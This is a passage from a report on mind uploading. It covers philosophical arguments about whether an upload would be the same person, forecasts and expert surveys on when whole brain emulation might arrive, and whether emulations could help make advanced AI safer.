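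The closest-continuer theory avoids this result. The patient has Clara's body as well as her psychology, so she is the better successor and she is Clara. If the scan had destroyed the brain, the upload would have been the only candidate and would have been Clara instead. But if Clara is whoever is the best successor at each moment, the upload becomes Clara when the patient dies on Friday. The upload was somebody else until then, so the upload running on Saturday can't be the same person as the one running on Thursday, although nothing has happened to the computer. A defender could say that the best successor on Monday is Clara from then on, so Clara died with the patient. Her survival would still have depended on whether the scanner damaged a brain the upload no longer needed.

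Chalmers notes that some people find it unacceptable for survival to depend on outside facts in this way. Some facts about people do depend on distant events, as when a woman becomes a widow because of an accident a thousand miles away. But it is much harder to believe that she could cease to exist because of a distant event that has no effect on her, and this is the best reason to accept step 4.

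### Sending a shoe by telegraph

Olson thinks the branching problem is a symptom of a deeper problem. People appear to be material things, and he argues that a material thing can replace all its parts over time but not all at once. Moving one therefore requires moving some of its matter. Nobody can send a shoe or a dog by telegraph, however complete the description. If Clara is an animal, she was once an embryo, which the computer never was, and she stays in the hospital. If she is a brain, she stays there too. In either case, Clara remains the patient throughout the week and dies on Friday.

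Olson also describes a puzzle that involves no branching. Two societies have a scan of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain from shortly before his death in 1951. The British society wants a replica to question about his work, because interrogating the man himself would be cruel. The Austrian society wants to bring back the real Wittgenstein to attract tourists. Both would use the scan in exactly the same way. If that procedure brings back the original, no one could make a mere replica, yet originals and replicas surely differ.

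According to Olson, the philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider make a related objection, that uploading would leave a gap in a person's existence and that material things can't have gaps. Olson doesn't follow their argument for the second claim, and the claim is open to doubt. Many people would say that a watch still exists after a jeweler has taken it apart and put it back together, even if there was no watch while it was in pieces. But the jeweler reuses the pieces, while an upload reuses none of the person's original material, so the example doesn't show that a person could survive a scan.

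Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, tests the bodily view with a different choice. Aliens tell you that within twelve hours you will have a stroke that will destroy many of your memories and much of your intelligence. They can't prevent it, but they can build a perfect replica of you with healthy arteries, and only one of the two bodies may live. The thought experiment assumes that you choose selfishly and would rather live with the damage than die. Walker says that most people he has asked choose the replica, which makes little sense if the replica is someone else.

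He also imagines scientists discovering that, throughout history, alien machines have replaced every sleeping person's body with an exact copy each night. On a bodily view, nobody is more than a day old. Walker expects that people would still go on raising their children and using their driving licenses. They probably would, but they would behave the same way if the bodily view were true and nobody had noticed each night's deaths. The stroke case is a better test because people must choose in advance, though Walker's poll was small and informal.

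### One person in two copies

Walker's own solution is to distinguish types from tokens. If the word "the" appears twenty times on a page, there are twenty tokens of a single type. *Hamlet* is also a type, so people can still read the play even though Shakespeare's manuscript is lost. If Clara is a type, the patient and the upload are two tokens of one person, who still exists after one token dies on Friday. Walker accepts that losing the original token is a real loss, but thinks a large enough benefit may justify it.

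In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object that can have many instances, as a book can have many copies. Chalmers and the leading theories of identity treat a mind as a particular thing, so Goldwater concludes that Chalmers's defense of uploading fails.

Olson cannot take seriously the idea that a person is a pattern, because patterns don't do anything or change. Rearranging a square of chairs into a circle doesn't make the square itself circular. Clara, by contrast, falls asleep, wakes up and changes her mind. It is harmless to call her an instance of a pattern, but every other object is one too, and the instance that is Clara is the one in the hospital.

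The type view also has trouble with change over time. By Wednesday the patient and the upload have different memories, so a type that requires an exact match no longer includes both. A looser type has to include Clara at six and at sixty without including other people who resemble her. The obvious solution is to require each stage to grow out of an earlier one, but that brings back psychological continuity and its problem with branching.

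### Two people, or one who branches

The philosopher David Lewis defended a theory in 1976 that is consistent with the logic of identity. On this theory, a person is a series of stages spread over time, and two people can share some of their stages, as two railway lines can share a stretch of track. Two people were therefore in Clara's bed on Monday morning, sharing a single set of thoughts. Their lives separated that afternoon, and only one of those lives ended on Friday.

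Olson thinks this may be the best defense of uploading. Its drawback is that the number of people in the bed on Monday morning depends on what the technicians do later that day. It also makes survival partly a question of definition. The theory allows any stages to make up an object, so Clara's stages before the scan and the upload's stages after it make up one, but so do the first half of Clara's life and the second half of her sister's. A defender of uploading still has to show that the combination of Clara and the upload should count as a person.

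Defenders of branching identity say that Clara's consciousness continues in both the patient and the upload. They point to patients who have survived the removal of half their brain. In other patients, surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves, and each half can then respond to some tests separately. If either half would be enough for survival on its own, it seems arbitrary to say that neither continues the patient when both are working.

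Scientists disagree about whether these patients have two streams of consciousness. Even if they do, two separate streams can't both be identical to the earlier one, because then they would be identical to each other. Defenders reply that by "identity" they mean a kind of continuity that can divide. The idea is coherent, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the upload is Clara in the ordinary sense in which the patient in the bed is the woman who arrived on Sunday.

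The view also leads to strange advice. Some defenders think destructive scanning is better than harmless scanning because it leaves no biological branch behind to die. On that reasoning, Clara should let the scanner destroy her brain on Monday. But the patient, who is glad to have had four more days with her family, could reasonably disagree.

### If identity is not what matters

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that people who care about survival don't need identity. In his view, they need only a future person with the right psychological connections to them, which he called relation R. Unlike identity, relation R can hold with two people at once, so on Monday morning Clara can look forward to both futures, even if neither person will strictly be her. It would be odd to regard having two successors as being as bad as death, which would leave her with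 none. Chalmers considers this the optimist's best reply to the copy objection.

Parfit discussed a case much like Clara's, in which a scanner sends a replica of a man to Mars but leaves the original on Earth with a failing heart. In both cases, the copy has none of the original's thoughts or experiences from after the scan. Relation R therefore connects the upload to Clara as she was on Monday, but not to the patient as she is on Friday. If she made peace with her sister on Wednesday, the upload doesn't know. Parfit compared this with taking a sleeping pill that erases memories of the time just before sleep, which people don't regard as a kind of death. But the person who wakes up after the pill still has the same brain, while the patient on Friday has only a successor to the person she was on Monday.

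To test whether uploading preserves what matters, Olson imagines that kidnappers tell Clara before the scan that they will torture either the patient or the upload afterwards, and that she must choose which. If both have what matters, a selfish Clara should be indifferent. Olson would choose without hesitation to have the upload tortured and suspects that others would too, but he isn't very confident that such reactions are right. They may only reflect the fact that, in our experience, whoever feels a person's future pain has always had that person's body. Even so, Parfit's supporters need to explain why almost everyone would have the same preference.

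*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* uses Parfit's reasoning against people who hope to live forever. On the intuitive view of identity, people have good reason to want to survive, but it is hard to see how they could survive as software. On a revisionary view like Parfit's, they might survive as software, but he argued that survival on this view isn't what matters. Someone who wants to upload must either explain why that sort of survival is worth wanting or find a reason to upload that doesn't involve surviving. Many people would be content with the second option. A scientist, for example, might want an upload to finish her research, just as she might want a student to.

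### Replacing Clara slowly

The copy objection needs two candidates, and gradual replacement seems to produce only one. Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing 1 percent of a brain each month with circuits that do the same work. He argues:

1. Replacing 1 percent of a brain doesn't replace the person, so whoever is there each month is the same person as the month before.
2. If so, the person after 100 months is the original person.
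3. So the original person survives with a wholly artificial brain.

A critic might deny that a person always survives having 1 percent of their brain replaced. Chalmers would then make the steps smaller, until the critic had to say that replacing a single neuron can kill someone. The critic might instead say that Clara gradually fades away. Chalmers replies with the objection that Wang faced, that the brain's normal turnover would then be killing people too.

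He adds a second argument for the case in which the patient stays awake. If each replacement leaves her experience unbroken, she has a single stream of consciousness, and it is hard to believe that she died partway through it. This assumes that the artificial parts support experience, which the critic has granted here.

Chalmers then speeds up the operation. If someone can survive a replacement that takes years, there is no obvious reason why one that takes hours or minutes should be fatal. At the limit, the whole brain is replaced at once, which looks much like destructive uploading, so someone who would survive the slow operation may survive the instant one too. He thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages matter. A ship can remain the same ship while carpenters replace its planks one by one, but not if they burn it and build another to the same plan.

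Weber develops that reply in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, answering Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, who argue that the speed of replacement can't matter. At 1,000 neurons a second, the operation would take about 1,000 days. To finish Clara's brain between Monday and Friday, surgeons would have to replace about 250,000 neurons a second. Wiley and Koene see no believable speed at which survival would suddenly turn into death, and they don't think survival could fade smoothly as the speed increased.

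Weber answers that speed is only a sign of immanent causation, which matters more. An object persists because its own earlier states bring about its later ones. During a slow replacement, each new part joins a working brain, and what the brain does next still depends mostly on what it was doing before. When technicians build a new brain from a scan, an outside process sets its entire state at once. Weber concludes that a person can reasonably expect to survive gradual replacement but not scanning. Olson had dismissed this combination of views, doubting that anybody held it.

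The distinction is real, but it is one of degree. During the slow operation, a device also has to measure each neuron and adjust its replacement, so some of the causation is still external. Slow replacement also doesn't entirely avoid the copy objection. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes asked what would happen if someone kept a ship's old planks as they were replaced and put them back together. If surgeons kept Clara's neurons alive and rebuilt her brain from them, there would be two candidates on Friday, one with the original cells and the other with the unbroken stream of thought.

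Corabi and Schneider are also pessimistic about gradual uploading, because they think it raises the same problems as instant uploading. Their view is most plausible if the neurons' work moves bit by bit to a computer elsewhere. If the chips stay in the skull, Clara is more like a patient with an artificial hip, whom even Olson could regard as the same animal. But she would still have to leave her body to live as software. Chalmers is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival. He leans toward optimism about destructive scanning, but says he would hesitate before going through with it.

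### Agar's wager

Someone unsure which of these theories is right may still have to decide whether to upload. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Agar (2011) argues that the prudent choice is to refuse. His argument rests on doubt about whether an upload would be conscious, but it applies equally to doubt about whether the upload would be the same person, because the person who uploads dies if either doubt is correct.

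| | The upload is conscious and is you | It isn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuse** | You live, with modest enhancements | You live, with modest enhancements |
| **Upload and destroy your brain** | You live, with far greater enhancements | You are dead |

Agar thinks that even a person who is 80 percent sure of surviving should refuse. To check this, let p be the chance of survival, V the value of life as an upload and R the value of life without uploading, and count death as zero. Uploading is then the better bet only if

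p × V > R

If the overall chance is 80 percent, V has to be more than 1.25 times R, and if it is 50 percent, V has to be more than twice R. Someone might think the upload has an 80 percent chance of being conscious and, if it is conscious, a 50 percent chance of being the same person. The overall chance is then 40 percent, so V has to be more than 2.5 times R.

None of these ratios is very large, so Agar's argument depends on his claim that an uploaded life wouldn't be much better. He compares the choice to a lottery. Most people would take a one-in-ten chance of $1 million over a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although the average winnings are the same, because the first million buys most of what they want. He expects that people who can already live for centuries in good health will feel the same about becoming vastly more intelligent. They may even dread it if it could make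 them stop caring about their children.

Someone with different values would reach a different answer. If a person expects to live 150 years in a body and 10,000 years as an upload, and values every year equally, V is about 67 times R, and a 2 percent chance of survival is enough to justify uploading. Agar also assumes that medicine will extend life before uploading arrives, and R is much smaller if it doesn't.

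For Clara, R is only four days. If uploading would give her another 40 years, which she values at the same rate, even a destructive scan on Monday would be worth it at odds of one in 3,650. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for someone with a terminal illness. Clara's actual scan is harmless, so she doesn't lose even the four days, and a scan made after death doesn't shorten anyone's life either. The wager is therefore an argument against destructive uploading for healthy people, and hardly applies to those who plan to have their brains preserved when they die.

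*Searle's wager*, a reply to Agar, objects that nobody could live by the principle of avoiding anything that might entail death, since too many actions might. This counts against Agar where he writes that anyone who is less than certain should refuse. But he also says that the probability of death must be more than tiny, and the calculation above doesn't need the principle. A more serious problem is that his table includes no outcome worse than death. If the upload would be Clara, and whoever owned the server might mistreat it for centuries, even a dying woman could have a good reason to refuse.

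### What the objection leaves alone

The copy objection casts doubt on the hope of living forever through uploading, but it doesn't affect whether uploads could exist, how many there could be or how useful they would be. If Clara was an accountant, her upload could do her job whether or not it is Clara, and it would still be part of Bostrom's total of possible future minds.

The objection could delay an economy of uploads, because fewer people would volunteer for a destructive scan they regarded as death. But Hanson's economy needs only a small number of originals, and some people would agree to the scan for the sake of their families, their work or the wages of their copies.

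Questions about identity would come up again in that economy, because each of Hanson's short-lived "spurs" would end up in the patient's position on Friday. A spur that has worked for an afternoon has memories that no other copy shares. On Parfit's view, ending it may be no worse than forgetting the afternoon. If each copy is a person in its own right, the economy depends on millions of deaths.

### Whether the idea is confused

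Some critics say that the idea of preserving a person by uploading them is conceptually confused, not just unlikely to work. They are right about some descriptions of uploading. It is contradictory to say that the patient and the upload are both identical to Clara but not to each other. People also talk of "transferring" a mind, as if it left the brain when it entered the computer, but a scanner only makes a record. And people who say that a person is "a pattern" often don't specify which pattern, or explain how a pattern could feel anything.

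But each of these mistakes can be corrected without giving up uploading. Lewis's shared stages, Parfit's relation R and the rule against branching are all consistent, and so is the bodily view. As in many philosophical disputes, each side has to accept something hard to believe. The bodily view, for example, implies that a replica with all your memories matters no more to you than a stranger. Olson, who thinks uploading is probably impossible for people like us, says his reactions about what matters could be mistaken, and Chalmers finds the whole question very puzzling.

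There may also be no hidden fact about whether the upload is the same person. Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)*, suggest that society partly constructs identity. Clara's sister and the courts would have to decide whether to treat the upload as Clara, and their decisions might help to settle who it was. That is plausible for questions about her house and her marriage. It is much less plausible when the patient asks on Friday whether she is about to stop existing, because a judge's ruling would not change what she could expect to experience.

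Blackmore gives a more radical answer in *She won't be me*. She thinks that people have no lasting self even in ordinary life, that each conscious moment has a new, short-lived self, and that people should be willing to let each one go. If she is right, the Clara who woke up on Tuesday was already not the Clara who fell asleep on Monday, so uploading couldn't deprive her of a lasting self. The copy objection would then rule out ordinary survival too, because staying in the hospital bed wouldn't have preserved Clara either.

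## When it might happen, and whether that is soon enough to matter

Critics who drop the claim that uploading is impossible can still argue that it will arrive too late to matter. Whether it does depends on who is waiting. A woman of 70 may have twenty years left, and people who want uploads to help make AI safe may have only a few. Bostrom's galactic civilization could wait a million years and lose little.

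### Forecasts that have come due

In July 2009 Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, told an audience in Oxford that his team could build a simulated human brain in ten years. In 2013 the European Commission backed the idea with the Human Brain Project, a ten-year program with a planned budget of about €1 billion. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed a protest letter in 2014, and Markram lost his place in the project's leadership the next year. When the program ended in 2023, it had produced brain atlases and a shared computing platform, but no simulated human brain. Blue Brain's best-known model, from 2015, had about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. A human brain has nearly three million times as many. Prosthetic Gods' *Uploading Yourself to the Cloud* notes that Blue Brain closed in 2024.

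In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil called the end of the 2030s a conservative projection for successful uploading. That is about 13 years away, and nobody has yet mapped a mouse's brain. Project 2045, a Russian venture, set 2045 as its deadline. Cogburn counts it as part of the hype of its time and thinks optimism has waned since Markram's promise.

In their more careful 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power an emulation would need at several levels of detail, and the earliest year in which $1 million would buy it. For simple spiking neurons they gave 10¹⁸ operations per second and 2019. For a detailed electrical model of each cell they gave 10²² and 2033, and if the cells' metabolism matters too, 10²⁵ and 2044. The first supercomputer to pass 10¹⁸, Frontier in Tennessee, did so in 2022, three years later than forecast, and cost about $600 million, roughly 600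 times the forecast price. The error made little difference, because nobody had a map of a human brain's wiring to run on such a machine.

This record is a good reason to distrust predicted dates, especially those based on trends in computing or made by people who need funding. It is much weaker evidence about whether uploading is possible, since a missed ten-year deadline shows only that ten years wasn't enough. The field has also changed. According to an introduction to the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, nobody had a computational model of even a worm when Blue Brain started.

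### The dates people give now

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or a young zebrafish in three to eight years. If that works, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons allows for ten times the cost, and for delays of ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 years for the human. Someone who is 40 in 2026 would be about 62 when human emulation arrived on the optimistic schedule, and between 82 and 112 with the delays.

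Those dates are for a generic human brain, because researchers would have to pool data from many individuals. Schons considers emulating one person, with that person's memories and character, even more speculative, so the late 2040s date is not a forecast for uploading.

The Allen Institute also says that human emulation is probably a few decades away, and gives the same three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish. But its article is about the 2025 report, which one of its own researchers helped to write, so its forecast shouldn't count as a second opinion. All these dates also depend on money. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work specifically on brain emulation.

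Some advocates expect a much longer wait. Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who campaigns for brain preservation, says in Mindful's *Would You Upload Your Brain to the Cloud?* that the first upload is at least 50 years away and routine uploading 100. In Scientific American's *Can Our Minds Live Forever?* he puts a future of uploaded people "probably centuries away", though he is "virtually certain" that uploading is possible. Cognitive Wonderland's *Mind Uploads Aren't Happening Anytime Soon* is skeptical in tone but takes nearly the same position. It accepts that uploading is a coherent idea but argues that fiction, such as the comedy series *Upload*, set in 2033, makes it look far too easy.

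Neuroscientists in general are closer to Hayworth's view than to Schons's. In 2025 Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston of Monash University and colleagues published a survey of 312 of them, and the median respondent expected a human emulation around 2125.

| Forecast | Small animal | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schons | Fly or fish, 2029–2034 | 2030s, or up to 10 years later | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
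| Median of 312 neuroscientists | Worm, about 2045 | About 2065 | About 2125 |

The two forecasts already disagree about emulating small animals, so the next decade should show which is more accurate. If nobody has emulated a fly by 2034, little support will remain for Schons's later dates.

People who plan to have their brains preserved hope to be uploaded even if the technology arrives after they die. In 2018 Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, paid a $10,000 deposit to join the waiting list of Nectome, a preservation company. He assumed that his brain would be "uploaded to the cloud", according to Costandi (2026), in *Afterlife*. If preservation keeps what matters, a brain preserved in 2050 can wait until 2125 as easily as until 2051, provided somebody looks after it and wants to revive the person.

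Imitations of people will be on sale long before then. MIT Technology Review's *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) rates "mindclones", AI-built avatars that resemble a particular person, as "available in unconscious formats". In this report's terms these are simulations, and improving them would not bring emulation closer.

### What the surveys asked

About 70 percent of the neuroscientists in Zeleznikow-Johnston's survey agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of patterns of connection and synaptic strengths. But their median estimate was only about a 40 percent chance that anyone could, even in theory, extract any long-term memories from a static picture of a brain's structure. They gave about the same chance that a preserved brain's structure would be enough for a successful emulation. Neuroscientists interested in preservation may have been more likely to respond,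 which would raise these figures. Still, 40 percent is far from certainty either way, so critics can't cite these neuroscientists as thinking the idea absurd.

*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* surveyed a much smaller and more sympathetic group. Of the 46 people invited, all of whom work on preserving bodies or brains, 22 replied between April and June 2025. On almost the same question about memory, 17 of 21 (81 percent) agreed, but if two of them had answered differently, the share would have fallen to the neuroscientists' level. The practitioners thought emulation was the method of reviving today's preserved patients most likely to be developed first. They rated molecular nanotechnology, which would repair the original brain, as nearly as feasible. But they disagreed about whether emulation would count as revival. People in this field have good reason to hope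 that it would, so their doubts are stronger evidence than their optimism.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues have also surveyed American physicians, and Costandi reports that more than a quarter found it somewhat or very plausible that preservation could make future revival possible. Physicians have less at stake than the practitioners, but most have no special knowledge of connectomes.

The 2020 PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran mainly among academic philosophers in the English-speaking world, asked about survival rather than timing: "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" About 54 percent accepted or leaned toward death, and about 27 percent toward survival. The question presupposes a working emulation, so the majority weren't saying that uploading can't be done. Respondents could have chosen "death" either because they thought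 the emulation would feel nothing or because they thought it would be somebody else.

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people about conscious computers of every kind. The respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 20 philosophers and other academics, and seven professional forecasters. The 90 percent median for "possible in principle" therefore comes largely from people who already took the subject seriously. Respondents were to count only minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare, meaning that their lives could go as well or as badly as a person's. The median probabilities that the first such mind would be created were 20 percent by 2030, 40 percent by 2040, 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100.

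Selection bias may have affected these dates less than one would expect. Caviola and Saad cite a larger and more representative survey in which AI researchers and the American public both gave conscious AI a 50% chance of existing by 2050. But both groups could be making the same mistake, and neither estimate is for brain emulation, which Caviola and Saad's respondents thought unlikely to produce the first digital mind.

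Surveys measure opinion, so they can't settle whether uploading is possible. They can test claims about opinion, such as the claim that no serious neuroscientist believes in uploading, and show which doubts are common among people who know the subject. The experts surveyed have mostly doubted that a preserved brain holds enough information or that the person would survive, and few have had to say which law of nature would make uploading impossible.

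### What AI can and cannot speed up

All these dates could change if AI does the research. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, expect AI to drive much of the progress in mapping brains. AI has already changed the estimates for mapping a mouse's brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, concluded that this could take 17 years, with imaging costing $200 million to $300 million and human proofreading $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks five years and $100 million might be enough, largely because software can take over the proofreading and newer methods make neurons easier to tell apart.

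Beyond that point, better software helps less. The Wellcome plan needed 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Suppose, for illustration, that the other 12 years were all analysis and that AI did it a hundred times faster:

5 + 12 ÷ 100 ≈ 5.1 years

Making the analysis instantaneous would then save only another six weeks. To go faster, researchers would need more microscopes or a different way of imaging.

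The same holds for the rest of the work. Fixatives and gels take time to act, no matter how skilled the chemist is. Neurons in a dish need one to three months to mature before researchers can study how their synapses change. Researchers also have to run an emulated mouse for weeks or months, because errors in its plasticity rules can take a long time to show. Schons doubts that AI's gains at some stages will multiply across a chain of dozens of steps, each of which can fail and delay the next. New findings could also add steps, for example if a model turned out to need hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few.

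### After advanced AI, and how soon after

The 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* uses these physical limits to argue that emulation will miss the period when it might have helped with AI. The first half of its argument is that AGI will arrive before emulation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on computing trends put AGI in the 2030s, and that some leaders of AI companies expect it within one to four years. The latest large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. Schons hopes for a human emulation at about the same time, but the survey's median was 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. In Caviola and Saad's survey, 89 percent thought digital minds of any sort were unlikely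 to arrive before AGI.

The second half of the argument concerns what happens next. Suppose an AGI takes over all the analysis and experimental design. Three jobs remain, and they have to happen mostly in order:

1. Learn how neurons and synapses change over hours and days, from experiments on cells or very detailed simulations.
2. Scan and emulate at least one mouse, to check that the scan recorded enough and that the rules work.
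3. Scan a human brain.

The order matters because scanning destroys the brain. A team that later learned it had missed an important molecule couldn't go back and label it.

The human scan would be a large industrial project even then. If technicians cut the brain into 1.2 million blocks, each a cubic millimeter, and the slowest chemical stage takes two days, a one-year scan means keeping

1.2 × 10⁶ ÷ 365 × 2 ≈ 6,600 blocks

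in that stage at any time. A big laboratory could manage that. Imaging is harder, since it would take roughly 16,000 fast microscopes, and manufacturers now make a few hundred of the relevant kinds a year. The essay arrives at a total of about six months if everything works the first time and somebody spends around $10 billion. It considers more than a year realistic, and longer still if a cautious team tries monkeys before people.

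These rough sums give a minimum. Amodei, who expects uploading to take longer than the five to ten years after powerful AI that his essay covers, may well be closer to the truth. But if AGI arrived in 2032 and emulation took another ten years, the first emulated human would run in 2042, before Schons's date and 83 years before the neuroscientists' median. So a critic who says that AI will overtake uploading can't easily also claim that nobody alive today will see uploading.

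Once emulations existed, they would be poor value as workers. The essay assumes 20,000 H100 chips for each one, which is fewer than a full record of every synapse would need without compression. At $2 an hour per chip:

20,000 × $2 = $40,000 per hour

By one estimate, an emulation might run at up to five times human speed, although the largest brain model so far ran at 1/120 of human speed. An hour of an emulated person's work would then cost between $8,000 and $40,000, or 40 to 200 times the $200 that a senior professional might charge. Cheaper chips would lower that cost, but they would make AI cheaper as well. This makes Hanson's economy of cheap ems less likely, but it doesn't affect someone who wants to live on and can pay.

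### Uploads as a route to safer AI

People who want emulations for safety propose several uses for them. Copies of trusted people could work on alignment or supervise AI systems. An emulated person could become smarter step by step, as in Yudkowsky's proposal, and end up as a superintelligence with human values. Researchers could also study an emulation to learn what human values are.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* rejects them all, at least for the early years of advanced AI. Emulated supervisors would be of little use if they arrived a year late and cost $40,000 an hour. Living people can already tell researchers about human values, and language models have learned a great deal about those values from human writing. The plan to enhance an emulated person could go wrong before any enhancement, since small errors in the rules of plasticity might make an upload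 of a wise and careful person act drunk. Making that person much cleverer would be a bigger change than any drug produces, and engineers may not understand the results any better than they understand an AI they built themselves.

Yudkowsky could accept much of this, because his plan begins with a halt to AI development. The essay agrees that emulation makes most sense during a worldwide moratorium, and asks how much it would be worth to prepare now. Let h be the chance each month that the moratorium collapses, T the number of months it takes to build an emulation, and Δ the number of months that early spending saves. The spending makes a difference only if the moratorium fails during the months it saved, and the chance of that is about

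h × Δ × e^(−hT)

This is largest when h = 1/T. With T = 12 months, and 0.3 months saved by spending $100 million today, it comes to

0.3 ÷ (2.72 × 12) ≈ 0.9 percent

The essay takes 0.3 percent as more realistic, since nobody can choose how fragile the moratorium will be. It then guesses a 1 percent chance that the world agrees on a moratorium in which emulations are useful, and supposes that having them in time would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points:

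0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 3 in a million

It concludes that a $100 million investment is probably not worthwhile compared with other ways of reducing the risk from AI. But with eight billion people alive, three in a million is an expected 24,000 lives saved, at about $4,200 each, which is close to GiveWell's estimate for its best charities. The result depends almost entirely on the 1 percent chance of a moratorium, and someone who thought a moratorium ten times more likely would consider emulation research very good value.

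The 12-month figure also depends on an AGI already existing and being able to do the brain research while further development stops. Yudkowsky wants to stop before anyone builds one. Human researchers would then have to do much more of the work, with weaker AI to help, and the moratorium might have to last for decades. His plan therefore depends less on neuroscience than on whether governments can keep an agreement for that long.

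### Could the research itself do harm

Other opponents would welcome a finished emulation but think that trying to build one makes the world more dangerous. They reason like this:

1. Before anyone can emulate a whole brain, researchers will learn to emulate parts of it, such as the way neurons learn.
2. The parts that make people intelligent would also make AI more capable, and AI companies are richer and better at exploiting them.
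3. Whole brain emulation is very hard, so most projects will stop partway.
4. So the likely result is more powerful AI, without the emulated people who were supposed to keep it safe.

The first step is hard to dispute, and some neuroscientists hope for the second. The Allen Institute lists brain-inspired AI that learns more efficiently among the benefits of emulation research. Modelers who lack data may also be tempted to fill the gaps by training a model until it performs well. Such training would make the model more capable but not more human, and so less "pre-aligned".

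One response is to map the brain's wiring without studying its rules of learning. But an emulation that can't learn would be useful for perhaps a minute at a time, and language models can already do most of what it could do. Another response is to keep the project secret, but that would be difficult because it needs thousands of staff and microscopes.

The second step has the least evidence. AI has taken few detailed mechanisms from neuroscience so far. Proponents of the argument can answer that neuroscientists haven't yet found the powerful ones, which is possible, but then the danger is still a conjecture. The 2026 essay, though just as doubtful about emulation, estimates that $100 million of research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. As AI companies get closer to AGI by their own methods, a partly emulated brain could add less, and there is less time for a complete one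 to help.

Schons took up brain emulation mainly to limit the risks of AI, but is now less sure that it can, because AI has developed so fast. Schons now argues for it mostly on scientific and medical grounds. A model brain that let psychiatrists test treatments before giving them to patients would be useful in 2050 or in 2090, whatever had happened with AI by then.
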